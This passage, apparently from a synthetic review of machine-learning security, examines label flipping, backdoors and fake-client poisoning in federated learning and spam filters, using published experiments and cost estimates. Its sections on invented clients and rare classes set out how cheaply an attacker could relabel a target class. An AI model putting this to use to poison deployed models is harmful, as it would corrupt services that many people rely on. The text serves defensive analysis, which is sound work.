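Chen and colleagues tested backdoors, not label flipping. When clients had uneven data, different computing speeds and unreliable connections, the backdoors became less stable and their success varied more between datasets. Several still worked well on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. Chen and colleagues also list 14 federated-learning platforms and simulators. All 14 offer plain averaging, but only three list a robust rule such as Krum as a security feature, so the thresholds for plain averaging are the relevant ones for most of this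 software.

### Accuracy at 0.1% and 0.01%

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their limits on three datasets under plain averaging. They split the handwriting of 3,400 FEMNIST writers among 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 among 1,000, and Purchase, a set of shopping records, among 5,000. The server picked 25 or 50 clients per round. The data poisoners relabelled every class, either by reversing the order of the labels or by using the label to which a substitute model gave the lowest probability. The model poisoners sent arbitrarily large updates.

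The table gives overall accuracy. The last column gives the calculated drop, in points, if the model misclassified every example of one average-sized class and nothing else changed.

| Dataset | Classes | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients | Cost of losing one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 62 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% | 1.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 8.7 points |
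| Purchase | 100 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% | 0.9 points |

The paper reports inconsistent losses for FEMNIST. These figures come from its introduction, but its results section gives losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice. But they also call a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a production system, and by that standard the 10-point loss in the table is serious.

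They attribute the robustness to client sampling. When 34 of 34,000 clients are malicious and each round samples 50, about 95% of rounds include no malicious client, and training on honest clients' updates in those rounds can repair the damage from the others.

These experiments measured untargeted attacks by their effect on overall accuracy, so they do not show that a class-to-class attack would fail at the same fractions. On FEMNIST, a model could lose an entire class and still be more accurate than the one in the data-poisoning column. The accuracy used was also the highest reached in any round, with and without the attack, so it would not fall if a class disappeared in the last few rounds, when label flipping does the most lasting damage. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even in defended systems, although it has little effect as an untargeted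 attack. Their cost argument, however, applies whatever the attacker's goal.

#### Limits on data and update size

The data poisoners in these tests had unrealistically large datasets. Each FEMNIST attacker trained on 20,000 examples, while an average honest client had about 20. The attackers pooled their data and added noisy copies to reach that size. A phone couldn't process that much data in one round, so Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest a realistic maximum of 100 times the average. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy was negligible when up to 1% of clients were malicious, even if each had 1,000 times the average amount of data. The researchers conclude that a server can stop most untargeted data poisoning by limiting how much data each client contributes.

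A limit of 100 times the average may be too generous for a class-to-class attack, because the attacker can fill each malicious client's whole dataset with one class. An average FEMNIST class has about 10,800 images. If each of 34 malicious clients added 2,000 relabelled images of the source class, they would supply 86% of all images of that class. With a limit of 20 images each, they would supply 6%. This assumes that the server weights clients by dataset size. The damage would also come in bursts, since only one round in twenty includes a malicious client.

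Norm clipping, which limits the size of each update, also worked well in their tests. With 1% of clients malicious, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, and more elaborate rules did no better. Clipping takes about as much computation as plain averaging, whereas the computation for Multi-Krum grows with the square of the number of clients in a round, and a round can include up to 5,000 clients. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending altered updates, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with clipping and did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. But clipping does not affect label-flipping updates of ordinary size.

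### Federations of organisations

In a ten-member federation, one corrupted member makes up 10% of the clients, and three make up 30%. The main obstacle is getting into the organisations. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in this setting because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. A member that cheated would risk a lawsuit, and an outside hacker would have to stay inside the systems of a member, such as a bank, throughout training. *XFED* (2026), a paper on uncoordinated attackers, also dismisses coordinated attacks by several organisations as unrealistic.

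These arguments are weaker for label flipping. It needs no lasting control of the training software, because someone with access to one hospital's records could relabel a diagnosis once, before training starts. It also needs no coordination if that hospital treats most of the patients with the condition.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested data poisoning with 50 organisations and found no effect, but their attackers were individual customers or patients who gave bad data to otherwise honest organisations. Even when the researchers concentrated the bad users in a few organisations, honest organisations greatly outnumbered those few. The test does not cover the case where one of ten members relabels a whole class, and it too measured overall accuracy.

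### Invented clients

An attacker may not need to compromise real devices. An emulator can imitate many phones on one computer, and each imitation can join the federation as a separate, fake client. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) compared the cost of the two approaches. With devices such as traffic cameras and Wi-Fi routers in mind, they assumed that an attacker can rent a hijacked device for $1 and that 1% of such devices have the target app and its data. Under these assumptions, a compromised client with real data costs $100, because the attacker has to rent 100 devices to find one, while a fake client costs $1.

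They also tested a mixed attack, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the generated images to fake clients. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with 1,000 original clients and about 10% of clients malicious. The last three columns show how many percentage points overall accuracy fell, from 76% for the median and about 83.5% for the other two rules.

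| Attacker's clients | Cost | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 invented | $112 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 1.3 |
| 1 compromised, 110 invented | $111 | 42.5 | 54.2 | 35.2 |
| 5 compromised, 106 invented | $500 | 42.6 | 55.8 | 47.8 |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 49.3 |

An attacker with one compromised client could do nearly as much damage under median aggregation as an attacker with 100, at about a ninetieth of the cost. Under Multi-Krum, fake clients without real data had almost no effect. The attack was also much weaker on FEMNIST, where 378 fake clients lowered accuracy under median aggregation by only 2.5 points.

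All of these attackers wrote their updates directly and aimed to lower overall accuracy, so the accuracy losses do not carry over to label flipping, though the costs partly do. A label-flipping client needs examples of the source class, and an invented client has no data of its own. Public photographs would do for airplanes, but public examples of medical scans or private messages may not exist. Generating images doesn't always solve this. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the single compromised client had no cats, frogs or trucks, so the generator could make no images of those classes, and it had only one airplane, so the generated airplanes were all variations of that picture.

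How many fake clients can join depends on how well the server checks them. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that large apps such as Gboard and Siri can keep most of them out, but expect apps built on third-party code to be more vulnerable. *XFED* makes a similar point about verification. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the server keeps fake clients out, and argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should improve its checks before it deploys federated learning. Their limits therefore don't apply to a service with weak checks. Size still helps protect the largest systems, since an attacker would need about 111 million fake clients to make up 10% of a federation with a billion honest ones.

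### Rare classes

An attacker who controls a tiny share of all clients can control a large share of those that hold the source class. Suppose that a million phones take part and only 2,000 of them have any examples of the class. An attacker who compromises 1,000 phones at random, or 0.1%, gets about two of those 2,000. But an attacker who invents 1,000 clients, each with as many examples of the class as each honest holder has, supplies a third of all the class's examples. With 2,000 invented clients, or 0.2% of the federation, half of the class's examples are relabelled.

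This is the strongest objection to applying the 0.1% limit to label flipping, though it rests only on a calculation. Neither Shejwalkar and colleagues nor Mozaffari and colleagues tested an attack on a single rare class. The attacker would also need to know which class is rare and have examples of it.

### False "not spam" reports

Spammers have used coordinated mislabelling against webmail services, whose filters learn centrally from users' reports. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen describe how Google used clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" to rate senders and train its filtering rules. A false "not spam" report switches a message's label from one class to the other, just as a label-flipping client does.

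Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of these reports at a large webmail provider. Spammers were using compromised accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages and keep their sending addresses unblocked for longer. The researchers' detection method flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that the practice continued at Gmail, where some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead the filter, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. To prevent this, Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, much like the dataset limit for federated clients. He also recommends testing each new filter on a fixed set of correctly labelled messages before releasing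 it.

Attackers can also buy fake accounts in bulk. *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship* describes an attacker who used 25,860 fraudulent Twitter accounts to disrupt discussion of a Russian parliamentary election. Those accounts posted messages and did not train a classifier, but they are evidence that a market for false identities existed.

These cases are good evidence that attackers have a motive to flip labels and can control accounts in large numbers, but they are a weak basis for estimating what fraction of clients an attacker could control in a federated system. In a federation of a billion clients, 1.1 million would be 0.11%, close to the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed, but in one of 10 million it would be 11%. The published descriptions also don't give the share of "not spam" reports that were false, or the share of spam that got through as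 a result. The share of reports that were false could be much larger than the share of accounts that were compromised, because most honest users rarely look in their spam folder, as Taylor and colleagues point out.

An email account is also easier to exploit than a federated client. An attacker can vote from thousands of accounts on one computer, whereas a federated client has to run the training software, pass any device checks and be selected by the server. But a webmail provider can read the reported messages and compare different users' votes on them. A federated server receives only model updates, so an attacker who gets past the device checks is harder to catch.
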